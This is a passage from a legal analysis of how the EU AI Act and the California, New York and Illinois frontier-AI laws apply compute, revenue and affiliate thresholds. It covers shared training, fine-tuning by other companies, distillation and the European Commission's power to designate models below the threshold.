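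The words "on behalf of" also affect how much computation counts toward one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, training after the large pre-training run still develops the same model if the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. If another company modifies the model on its own account, the one-third rule for modifiers applies instead. Two companies that share the training may therefore prefer to describe themselves as independent businesses. The guidelines do not define "on behalf of". They call for case-by-case assessment of who made a modification, and list control over the model's weights as a possibly important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API (an interface to a model that runs on the provider's computers). The customer chooses the training data, but the provider usually keeps the weights, which suggests that the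 provider made the modification.

The provider is harder to identify when a consortium has a model developed by several organisations and puts it on the market. The Commission says that the coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be. This too needs case-by-case assessment, and the guidelines give no criteria for it. The uncertainty does not help the members stay below the EU threshold, because that threshold applies to the model. If ten members each contribute 2 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, the total is 2 × 10^25, whoever the provider is. But the guidelines do not prevent the members from choosing a coordinator with few staff and little money.

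Companies can also move the role of provider by contract when a model comes from outside the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission regards the developer as the provider, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". In that case the company selling the product becomes the provider, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

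### Whose computation is it in the state laws?

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the model definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the current New York text, has the same wording.

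This causes a problem in the earlier example, in which a friendly company performs the first 8 × 10^25 of a model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the developer performs the rest. The finished model may well be a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself. On a literal reading of California's law, there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody would owe the duties. The answer is probably different if the developer commissioned the first run, because it would then have initiated that training, and it arguably used the friendly company's computing power as a cloud customer uses rented chips.

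New York and Illinois also define "person" to include joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies planned the split together, they are arguably one person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53's definitions do not include "person", so a California court would have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning or on other statutes. The Illinois law omits the words about what "the person has used", which perhaps makes it easier to apply the law to the company that finished the training.

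Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical". That is true for a company that trains its models alone, but when companies share the work, the outcome could depend on the definition of "person". Neither New York nor Illinois defines "acting in concert", and neither law applies before 2027, so no court has interpreted the phrase in either law. It presumably requires more than a business relationship, since otherwise every cloud company would count as one person with its customers.

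### The $500 million revenue test

The $500 million test for a "large frontier developer" is based on the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. All three states define affiliates in the same words, as persons "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Parent and sister companies therefore count, even if they are connected to the developer through a chain of holding companies. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI or from the state in question.

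SB 53 uses the phrase "together with its affiliates" in its revenue test but not in its rules on computation. If a parent has two subsidiaries each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, no express rule in SB 53 combines their totals, although one could argue that the parent initiated all the training. In New York and Illinois, subsidiaries following the same parent's plan would find it hard to deny acting in concert.

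Control is also undefined. A majority of the votes is almost certainly enough, but it is unclear whether a 40% shareholder who appoints the chief executive controls the company. Because the revenue test uses the preceding year's figure, a company whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 does not become large until 2028.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The increase to $500 million was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions is meant to keep the test aimed at "well-resourced" frontier developers, according to the instructions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. But revenue is an uncertain guide to resources,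 because a young AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells much.

### New York's spending test and transfer rule

New York's legislature first defined a "large developer" by its spending. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act passed that year, applied the term to a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in aggregate on compute for training frontier models. A company with no customers could therefore qualify. The act valued compute at average published US cloud prices at the start of training, so a negotiated discount would not have lowered the figure. But it counted only the final training run, and the developer assessed the cost itself.

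An ordinary frontier model already had to have a compute cost above $100 million, so a developer that paid for one also passed the $100 million aggregate test. The aggregate test mattered mainly for distilled models, which could count as frontier models once their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A developer with ten distilled models at $8 million each would have spent $80 million and stayed outside the law, but three more would have brought its total to $104 million and made it subject to the law.

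The 2025 text had no affiliate rule to combine the spending of companies that paid for a model together, even if they belonged to the same group. If two companies each spent $60 million on a $120 million model, neither had spent $100 million. However, the text's definition of "person" already included groups acting in concert.

The 2025 version also covered sales. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties from then on, even if it had never trained a model or spent anything on compute. A seller that kept a licence to use the model would not have met this condition, so a developer could not pass on the duties while continuing to exploit the model. A developer could still have sold all the rights to a company with no assets, because the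 rule set no requirements for the buyer.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her recorded reasons for changing the law did not concern avoidance. MultiState reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, and that its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's own provisions. The compromise did not keep the spending test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue test as narrowing the group of large developers.

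The 2026 amendment removes some companies from the group and adds others. A company that spends $300 million training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year was a large developer under the 2025 version but is not one under the 2026 version. The amendment adds companies with high revenue and low training costs, and their number will probably grow as computing gets cheaper. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. That costs about $140 million at $2 an hour but $97 million at $1.40, and at the lower price the model would have fallen outside the 2025 definition.

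The amendment also dropped the transfer rule. A large frontier developer must now renew its disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its main owners, whenever ownership of the model changes. But a buyer that has not trained any models is not a frontier developer. Transferring a model to an outside buyer probably counts as deploying it, since New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The seller would then have to publish a transparency report. Any later duty to report incidents would stay with the seller, which may no longer know what happens to the model.

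### A subsidiary with a rich parent, and with two investors

Suppose a subsidiary with no revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for a parent that had $2 billion in revenue last year. The group offers the model in the EU and in all three states. Now suppose two investors that are not affiliated with each other replace the parent, each with $2 billion in revenue and half of the shares. The company still trains the model and pays for the compute.

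| Law | One parent | Two unaffiliated investors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed high-impact capabilities; the parent is the provider if it markets the model under its own name, otherwise the subsidiary is | Same presumption; the provider again depends on who markets the model |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer, because the parent's revenue counts | Frontier developer only, unless an investor has control |
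| New York, 2026 version | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer only, unless an investor has control or the two act in concert |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | As in New York |
| New York, 2025 version | Large developer if the compute cost exceeds $100 million | No change |

In the three states, whether the two investors are affiliates depends on what control means. Each can block the other but cannot decide alone. A court might treat this as joint control and count both investors' revenue, or it might find that nobody has control. If one investor held 60%, it would almost certainly be an affiliate, and its revenue would be enough.

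New York and Illinois offer another route. If the investors act in concert, for instance under an agreement to vote their shares together, they form one "person" that controls the company. The group is therefore an affiliate, and its $2 billion or more counts. This reading follows the definitions closely, but it needs evidence of coordination. The disclosure statement would help, since a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. However, only large frontier developers have to file one, so the state would not receive the list from a company that considers itself small.

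If the company is not a large frontier developer, it avoids the safety framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use and, in Illinois, the independent audit. In New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so the company's remaining transparency and incident-reporting duties are only weakly enforceable. But the company may not have intended to avoid anything, because taking money from several minority investors is an ordinary way to finance a start-up.

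When a subsidiary has a single parent, the affiliate rule makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer but does not transfer its duties to the parent. Unless the parent is itself a frontier developer, any penalty falls on the subsidiary, which may be unable to pay it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have addressed this problem by telling courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliates had acted "purposely and unreasonably" to limit liability. The clause would have affected who paid, but not whether a model was above the threshold. It would also have required a court to establish why the group had chosen its structure, whereas the affiliate test depends only on who controls whom.

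## When does a model built from another model fall under the rules?

Many companies that sell AI models start from weights that another company published or licensed, or train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Such a derivative model can be nearly as capable as the original, even though its maker used little compute. If the rules left derivatives out, a developer could avoid its duties by having an independent company finish its model. If the rules covered all derivatives, a hospital that adapts an open model to its own records would have the same duties as the company that trained the model. Legislators and regulators have tried to separate these cases by the share of compute the second company adds, a fixed amount of added compute, the training method, and how well the new model performs.

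### A share of the original compute

The EU AI Act contains no test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission supplied one in its 2025 guidelines. A company that changes a model independently of the original provider (a downstream modifier) becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It expects this "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the criteria it describes match the text published on 18 July 2025.

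The Commission chose a share because fine-tuning a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, fine-tuning on the same data could make a company the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. For an original with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

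Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to modify it and sells the result under its own name. The modification used 31% as much compute as the original training, so the company is not a provider under the Commission's test. But the model's total training compute is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for it to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the Act. The original provider never marketed this version, and the modifier has none of a provider's duties, so nobody has to notify the Commission or assess the risks.

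If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, the result is reversed and the modifier becomes a provider. The original model does not have systemic risk, so the limit is 3.3 × 10^22, and the modifier has used 75 times that. This applies even though the modifier cannot work out whether the total is above 10^25.

The fallback limits are usually lower than a third of the original model's true compute, so a modifier rarely gains by not asking for that figure. It can gain by finding a high estimate of it. For example, if a modifier uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, that is just over a third of the original's compute if the estimate is 7.4 × 10^24, but under a third if the estimate is 8 × 10^24. Those estimates differ by only 8%, well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers in estimating their own compute.

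For a single modification, this gap exists only if the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest total that can fall within it is about 1.33 × 10^25. A modifier that adds slightly more than the gap allows, such as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the 8 × 10^24 model, becomes a provider. The Commission counts the compute behind reused weights, so the company's first model as a provider counts as using 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and falls directly into the strictest class.

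The Commission's April 2025 draft would have closed the gap by also treating a modifier as a provider if the original model's training compute and the modifier's own together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time, according to *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a paper by Hacker and Holweg, a legal scholar and a management scholar. They supported the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines omit it without explanation. The rule would have been harsh on some companies that made small modifications, since a company that added 1% more compute to a model trained with 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken on the duties for a model with systemic risk.

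The final guidelines also have no rule on successive modifications. Suppose three unrelated companies in turn each add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model. Each adds 31% of the original compute, or 31%, 24% and 19% of the compute in the version it received. None of them is a provider on either measure, yet the final model has 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP. If each had added just under a third of the compute in the version it received, the three could have multiplied the original compute by almost 2.4. Adding up the work of unrelated companies would be difficult, though, because the last one would have to find out how much compute the others had used.

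A single company that fine-tunes a model in three rounds knows the total compute it used, which in this example is 94% of the original model's. The Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification", which a company could read as meaning each round separately. The better reading is probably that the rounds form one modification, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after pre-training as development of one model. But the guidelines do not extend that principle to modifiers.

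The share also depends on which computation each company counts. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which leaves out generating synthetic data. If 10^24 of the original's 8 × 10^24 went into generating data, only 7 × 10^24 counts. The modifier's 2.5 × 10^24 is then 36%, and it becomes a provider after all. The definition can also lower the modifier's share. If it uses 2 × 10^24 to update the weights and 4 × 10^24 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, its share of an original with 8 × 10^24 seems to be 25%, although all 6 × 10^24 would count towards the 10^25 threshold.

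The Commission justifies the test partly by what the original provider can foresee. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute will change that risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This implies that the original provider should account for smaller modifications in its own assessment, which seems reasonable for a model already above 10^25 FLOP. But the provider of an 8 × 10^24 FLOP model normally has no duty to assess systemic risk, so no one's assessment covers a smaller modification of that model.

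The guidelines also do not settle who is responsible if a smaller modification causes the original provider to breach its duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests contract terms for this, including audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines caused by the licensee's breach. A provider that publishes its weights has less room for such terms, because it loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its licence restricts modification.

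Hacker and Holweg accept one third as a baseline but argue that compute alone is a poor guide to risk. Even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They would therefore add consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong, and treat the modifier as a provider if either the compute or the review indicated a major change. Their test would also cover changes that involve no training. For example, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might bring the modifier under the rules, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive normally would not.

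This would make it harder to avoid the rules by keeping the compute low. But modifiers would do their own scanning, and a company that wanted to stay outside the rules would have a reason to find only minor risks. The scanning would also mean more work for the many small companies whose fine-tuning is harmless. Hacker and Holweg call this a moderate burden and reject the stricter option of treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests prove otherwise.

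### A developer's later versions of its own model

Under the Commission's final guidelines, a provider's later work on its own model never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. Under the draft, a provider that modified its own model with more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have created a distinct model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. That is less than 0.01% of the compute Meta used to pre-train its largest Llama 3 model, so almost every serious update would have counted as a new model.

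The AI Act Service Desk explains that providers constantly make small changes after release and often market a more heavily trained version under a new name. The Commission could not find a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, and chose the broad notion of a model for legal certainty.

This stops a provider from resetting its compute count by renaming a model, but it also lets later versions of models released before August 2025 benefit from the Act's transitional period. Suppose a provider released a model in June 2025 and, in November 2026, releases a much more capable version under a new name, after extensive reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained weights. The Commission would still treat this as the June 2025 model. The extra compute would count towards the threshold, but the provider would have until August 2027 to comply. The Service Desk acknowledges that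 the transitional period may apply to a current release, and that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public. Until August 2027, providers therefore have some reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are.

The US state laws use a narrower trigger for later versions. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same trigger in New York. SB 53 does not define a substantial modification, but a court could borrow the definition from an older California law. That law requires developers to publish documentation on their training data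 when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system (digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, 2025). It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning.

Even if the law defines a substantial change, a developer could divide one into many small updates. If it updates its model every month, it can argue that no single update is substantial, even though the December version is far more capable than the January one. This argument works only if the law compares each version with the one before it, rather than with the last version the developer reported on, and SB 53 does not settle which comparison applies. This is less of a problem in the EU, because providers there must keep their documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

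### A fixed amount of added compute

The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed in August 2024 set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million) created a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute figures.

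The cost condition would rarely have mattered. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 per hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. The hourly price would have to fall below 48 cents to bring that under $10 million.

The bill also had a separate class of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies with lighter fine-tuning. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer had trained a covered model with 2 × 10^26 operations and two other companies had in turn added 2 × 10^25 each, neither company would have reached 3 × 10^25, but the original developer would have remained responsible for the model. This was a heavy burden for developers that publish their weights,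 since they cannot control what others do with them. Models that started below 10^26 stayed outside both rules.

SB 53 has no separate rule for companies that modify existing models, but its definitions have much the same effect as a rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Computing power from the original training run counts towards whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

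In the earlier example of the friendly company, two companies could share the training of a model without either becoming a frontier developer. A similar problem arises without cooperation when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, adds 5 × 10^25 of its own and sells the result. The new model has a total of 2 × 10^26 operations and is clearly a frontier model. The company used only 5 × 10^25 of them, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer. The original developer is one, but it did not deploy the modified version, so it does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

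One could argue that a company that fine-tunes a frontier model inherits the original compute, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, and those include the original run. But then a student who fine-tuned an open frontier model on a single chip would also be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this, because it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, but does not list fine-tuning. The argument is easier to make in Illinois, where the definition does not depend on what "the person has used", but it would still cover the student.

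The table shows how much compute an independent company could add to models of different sizes before taking on a provider's or developer's duties, assuming it knew each model's original training compute.

| Original model | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | No rule on fine-tuning | 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No rule on fine-tuning | 10^26 |
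| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

The EU limit is the strictest for small original models and the loosest for very large ones. An independent company could add 3 × 10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model without becoming a provider, although the same compute spent on a new model would be 30 times the EU threshold. A fixed limit instead becomes stricter as models grow, because it applies to proportionally smaller changes. For example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP is only 3% of the compute used to train a 10^27 FLOP model. Whether that is too strict depends on how much such a change can do. Evidence that light fine-tuning can sharply improve particular skills or remove safeguards suggests that a low limit is at least defensible for the most capable original models.

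### Distillation

Of these state texts, only New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act singled out a training method. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that a model also counted as a frontier model if its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model and its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the normal threshold.

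The distilled model was itself a frontier model, so the clause also covered a model distilled from it, and so on down the chain. But a developer could have broken the chain with an intermediate model that cost $4 million. The definition also left out models the same size as their teacher, because it covered only "smaller" ones. It arguably left out models trained by reinforcement learning in which the teacher scored their attempts instead of supplying examples to copy, because it required a supervised learning technique. And because the act counted only the cost of the final training run, a developer could have spent heavily on generating teaching material and kept that run under $5 million.

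The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the governor signed the amendment on 27 March. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reproduces the amended definition, which covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds the formula for later modifications. MultiState also reports that New York adopted California's test for which models are covered. A National Law Review article still lists distilled models, but it predates the amendment's enactment and also keeps the $100 million cost test, which the amendment removed. The distillation clause probably disappeared simply because New York replaced its own definitions with California's.

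Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house and sells only a model distilled from it with 4 × 10^24. Under all three state laws, the smaller model is not a frontier model. Training the larger model still makes the developer a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must report on risks from internal use. But it must produce a transparency report on the smaller model only if that model is a "substantially modified version" of the larger one. This is plausible if the developer cut the larger model down and retrained what was left, but much less plausible if the smaller model started from random weights and only learned from the larger one's outputs.

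In the EU, the answer depends on two passages in the Commission's guidelines that are hard to reconcile. Suppose a provider trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a smaller one with 4 × 10^24, including the compute for generating private synthetic training data. The annex does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, so that total is well below the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and therefore treats all of a provider's development after a large pre-training run as work on the same model. If distillation counts as such development, the smaller model is part of the larger one and has the same systemic-risk status.

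The two passages are consistent if whether a model counts as new depends on where its weights came from. On this reading, a model cut down from its parent's weights descends from the parent's pre-training run and is the same model. A model with a large pre-training run of its own is new, and the annex excludes the parent's compute. A provider that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore start the smaller model from random weights, which takes more compute but still far less than the parent needed. The Service Desk's reference to versions "descended from the same large pre-training run" supports this reading, but it leaves open whether a model trained only on another model's outputs also descends from that model's run.

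The provider may have duties for the parent even if no customer ever uses it. According to the Service Desk, a provider that uses a model only internally has still placed it on the market if a product or service it offers to others in the EU depends on that model. A parent that exists to train a commercial model arguably meets that condition. The provider would then have to assess the parent's risks, while the model its customers use would remain outside the strictest class.

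### Similar performance

A legislature could regulate models by how well they perform, regardless of how developers made them. One clause in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 did this by covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The clause would have applied to distilled, merged and expanded models without naming those techniques, and companies could not have avoided it by dividing the compute among themselves.

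The reference to 2024 made the clause stricter every year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 needs about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. At the prices used above, the 2028 model would cost about $1.7 million to train, which a start-up or university could afford. A developer would also have had to forecast its results before training, and afterwards it could have disputed which benchmarks matter, or neglected the skills they measure.

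In June 2024 legislators replaced the performance clause with the condition that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented the cost condition as protection for start-ups. Better methods would have brought more and more developers under the performance clause, whereas cheaper computing would have let developers train larger models without meeting the cost condition. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted do not include the performance clause.

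The EU Act does have a performance test, under which a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase, so the test avoids SB 1047's problem of covering ever cheaper models. But as Hacker and Holweg point out, a model could lose its status when a better one appears, although it is no less dangerous than before. Their example is GPT-4 after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They prefer a fairly stable standard, based either on the most advanced models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, or on a capability threshold that rises only slowly. However, the more stable the standard, the sooner cheap distilled models will reach it, and the EU would then face the problem that California's legislators tried to avoid.

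Hacker and Holweg suggest considering both how a model was built and how it performs. If a developer distils a model from one above a threshold, or otherwise builds it to mimic such a model, the law would presume that it has the same capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. They propose this for the basic class of general-purpose models, but the reasoning would apply equally to systemic risk. The regulator would not have to compare the new model with the whole frontier, and a developer whose distilled model was much weaker could show this with test results. The proposal would still need a definition of distillation narrow enough to exclude models whose training data merely included some machine-written text from the web.

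## Can a regulator reach a model that stays below the threshold?

A developer can lawfully keep a capable model below a compute threshold, for example by distilling it from a larger one or publishing the synthetic data it trained on. The European Commission can still designate that model as part of the EU's strictest class. Under the definitions in California, New York and Illinois, no official has a similar power over a single model, so those state laws can reach it only if someone changes the definition for everyone.

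### Designation under Article 52(4)

A model that does not meet the test of high-impact capabilities in Article 51(1)(a) can still be classified as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), if the Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel that supports its enforcement work. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

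Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4) refers only to the first ground. Read strictly, it means that an alert that a small model has become as capable as the largest ones does not start the Article 52(4) procedure. This probably matters little, because the Commission could read such an alert and then act on its own initiative.

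Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. The table applies them to the distilled model from the earlier example, which has a count of 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Annex XIII criterion | The distilled model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low, since distillation usually aims at a smaller model |
| Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Perhaps a small dataset, but a good one, because a stronger model wrote it |
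| Training compute, or signs of it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use | Less than half the threshold |
| Types of input and output, the state of the art for each type, and special kinds of data such as biological sequences | Depends on the product |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Close to the parent, if the distillation worked |
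| High impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Likely for a successful commercial model |
| Number of registered end-users | Likely to be high, though the Act gives no figure |

The Act does not say how much weight each criterion carries or how many a model must meet. Three of the seven measure the scale of training, and a model designed to stay below the threshold will look harmless on those, so the European Commission would have to build its case on what the model can do and how many people use it. For agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

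The figure of 10,000 business users seems to be left over from an earlier design. In late 2023, a compromise text described in a note of the Council of the EU classified models by two thresholds, for training compute and business users. In the final Act, only compute creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the user figure is one of seven criteria.

The Commission may be able to designate a mediocre model because millions of people use it, since the Act includes the words "or an impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider could argue in court that wide use alone is not enough. The provider of a distilled model that is both strong and popular could not make this argument.

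The Commission also needs evidence. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including training compute and the number of parameters, and hand it over on request. Open-source providers below the systemic-risk class are exempt, though the Commission can download their models and test them. Closed models below the threshold are harder to examine. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. The article does not mention evaluating a model to decide whether to designate it. A provider could resist a demand for internal access on that ground, and the Commission would then have to rely on documents, published results and tests that any customer could run.

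### When the duties start

A provider designated under Article 52(4) must comply from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. Its earlier conduct stays lawful, even if it clearly designed the model to avoid the threshold.

Article 52(1) separately allows the European Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk when the provider has not notified it of the model. The Commission's guidelines apply this power to providers that should have notified and did not. Their duties run from the moment the model met the condition for notification, which may be months before the decision, and they may also face a fine.

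| | Provider notifies a model above 10^25 FLOP | Provider fails to notify | Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what | The provider, that the model does not belong in the class | The Commission, that the model met the condition; a compute count is enough | The Commission, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact |
| Start of duties | When the model met the condition | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
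| Way out | A successful rebuttal | Article 52(5) provides no reassessment | Request for reassessment after six months |

Suppose two providers each release a model in March and receive a designation in November. One counted its compute honestly at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The other had used 1.2 × 10^25 and did not disclose it. From November both have the same duties, but the second has also been in breach since it crossed the threshold, or since it knew that it would. This difference matches the line between avoidance and evasion. The Commission can therefore backdate the duties if it thinks a provider applied the counting rules wrongly, for instance by classing discarded samples as a failed experiment, but not if it accepts the count and objects only to the result.

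The Act arguably requires some providers to notify the Commission even if their models stay below the compute threshold. A model with high-impact capabilities meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) whatever its training compute, and Article 52(1) requires the provider of any model that meets this condition to notify. On that reading, the maker of a distilled model that matches the most advanced models breaks the law by not notifying. The Commission's guidelines are narrower. As long as no delegated act adds other tests, they list only two events that require notification: passing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities with enough compute to pass the one-third limit. In its FAQ, the Commission also tells providers of models below 10^25 FLOP that it does not expect them to notify or to follow the safety rules unless it designates their model, so it could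 hardly fine a provider for relying on that statement.

This makes designation a weak deterrent. A developer that plans its model to stay under the threshold faces no penalty for the attempt and takes on the duties only if the Commission notices the model and designates it. However, the guidelines allow no adjustment period after a designation under Article 52(4), so a provider without risk assessments or a system for reporting incidents would be in breach almost at once. A careful company might therefore prepare for the duties in advance, which would achieve part of the law's purpose.

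A provider can ask for reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation decision, and again six months after any refusal. The request must contain new reasons that have arisen since the designation, and the Commission may decline to reassess. The most natural new reason is that the model has fallen behind the frontier.

Renaming a designated model would not help its provider, because the Commission would still treat it as the same model. However, the provider could start a new pre-training run by distilling a small model from random weights, and the Commission would then have to begin the designation process again.

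### Leaving the class from above

To rebut the presumption for a model above 10^25 FLOP, a provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" under Article 52(2) that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission places the burden on the provider and asks for evidence of the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, before training is complete, forecasts of them. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools.

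The obvious candidates are models that are less capable than their compute count suggests, such as the merged model described earlier. Its provider could submit test results showing that it is far from the frontier. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so an argument that might work at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be much less likely to succeed at 5 × 10^26.

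A provider generally cannot remove its model from the systemic-risk class by adding safety measures. If it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors its customers, the Commission regards the systemic risk as mitigated but still present. Otherwise providers could cite their own mitigations to escape the duty to assess and mitigate risks, and nobody would have to check those mitigations.

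The duties still apply to a provider that contests the classification while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if it becomes known that the information was incomplete or misleading. This prevents a provider from avoiding the duties by submitting modest forecasts early, winning an exemption and then training the model much further. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

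### The Digital Markets Act as a precedent

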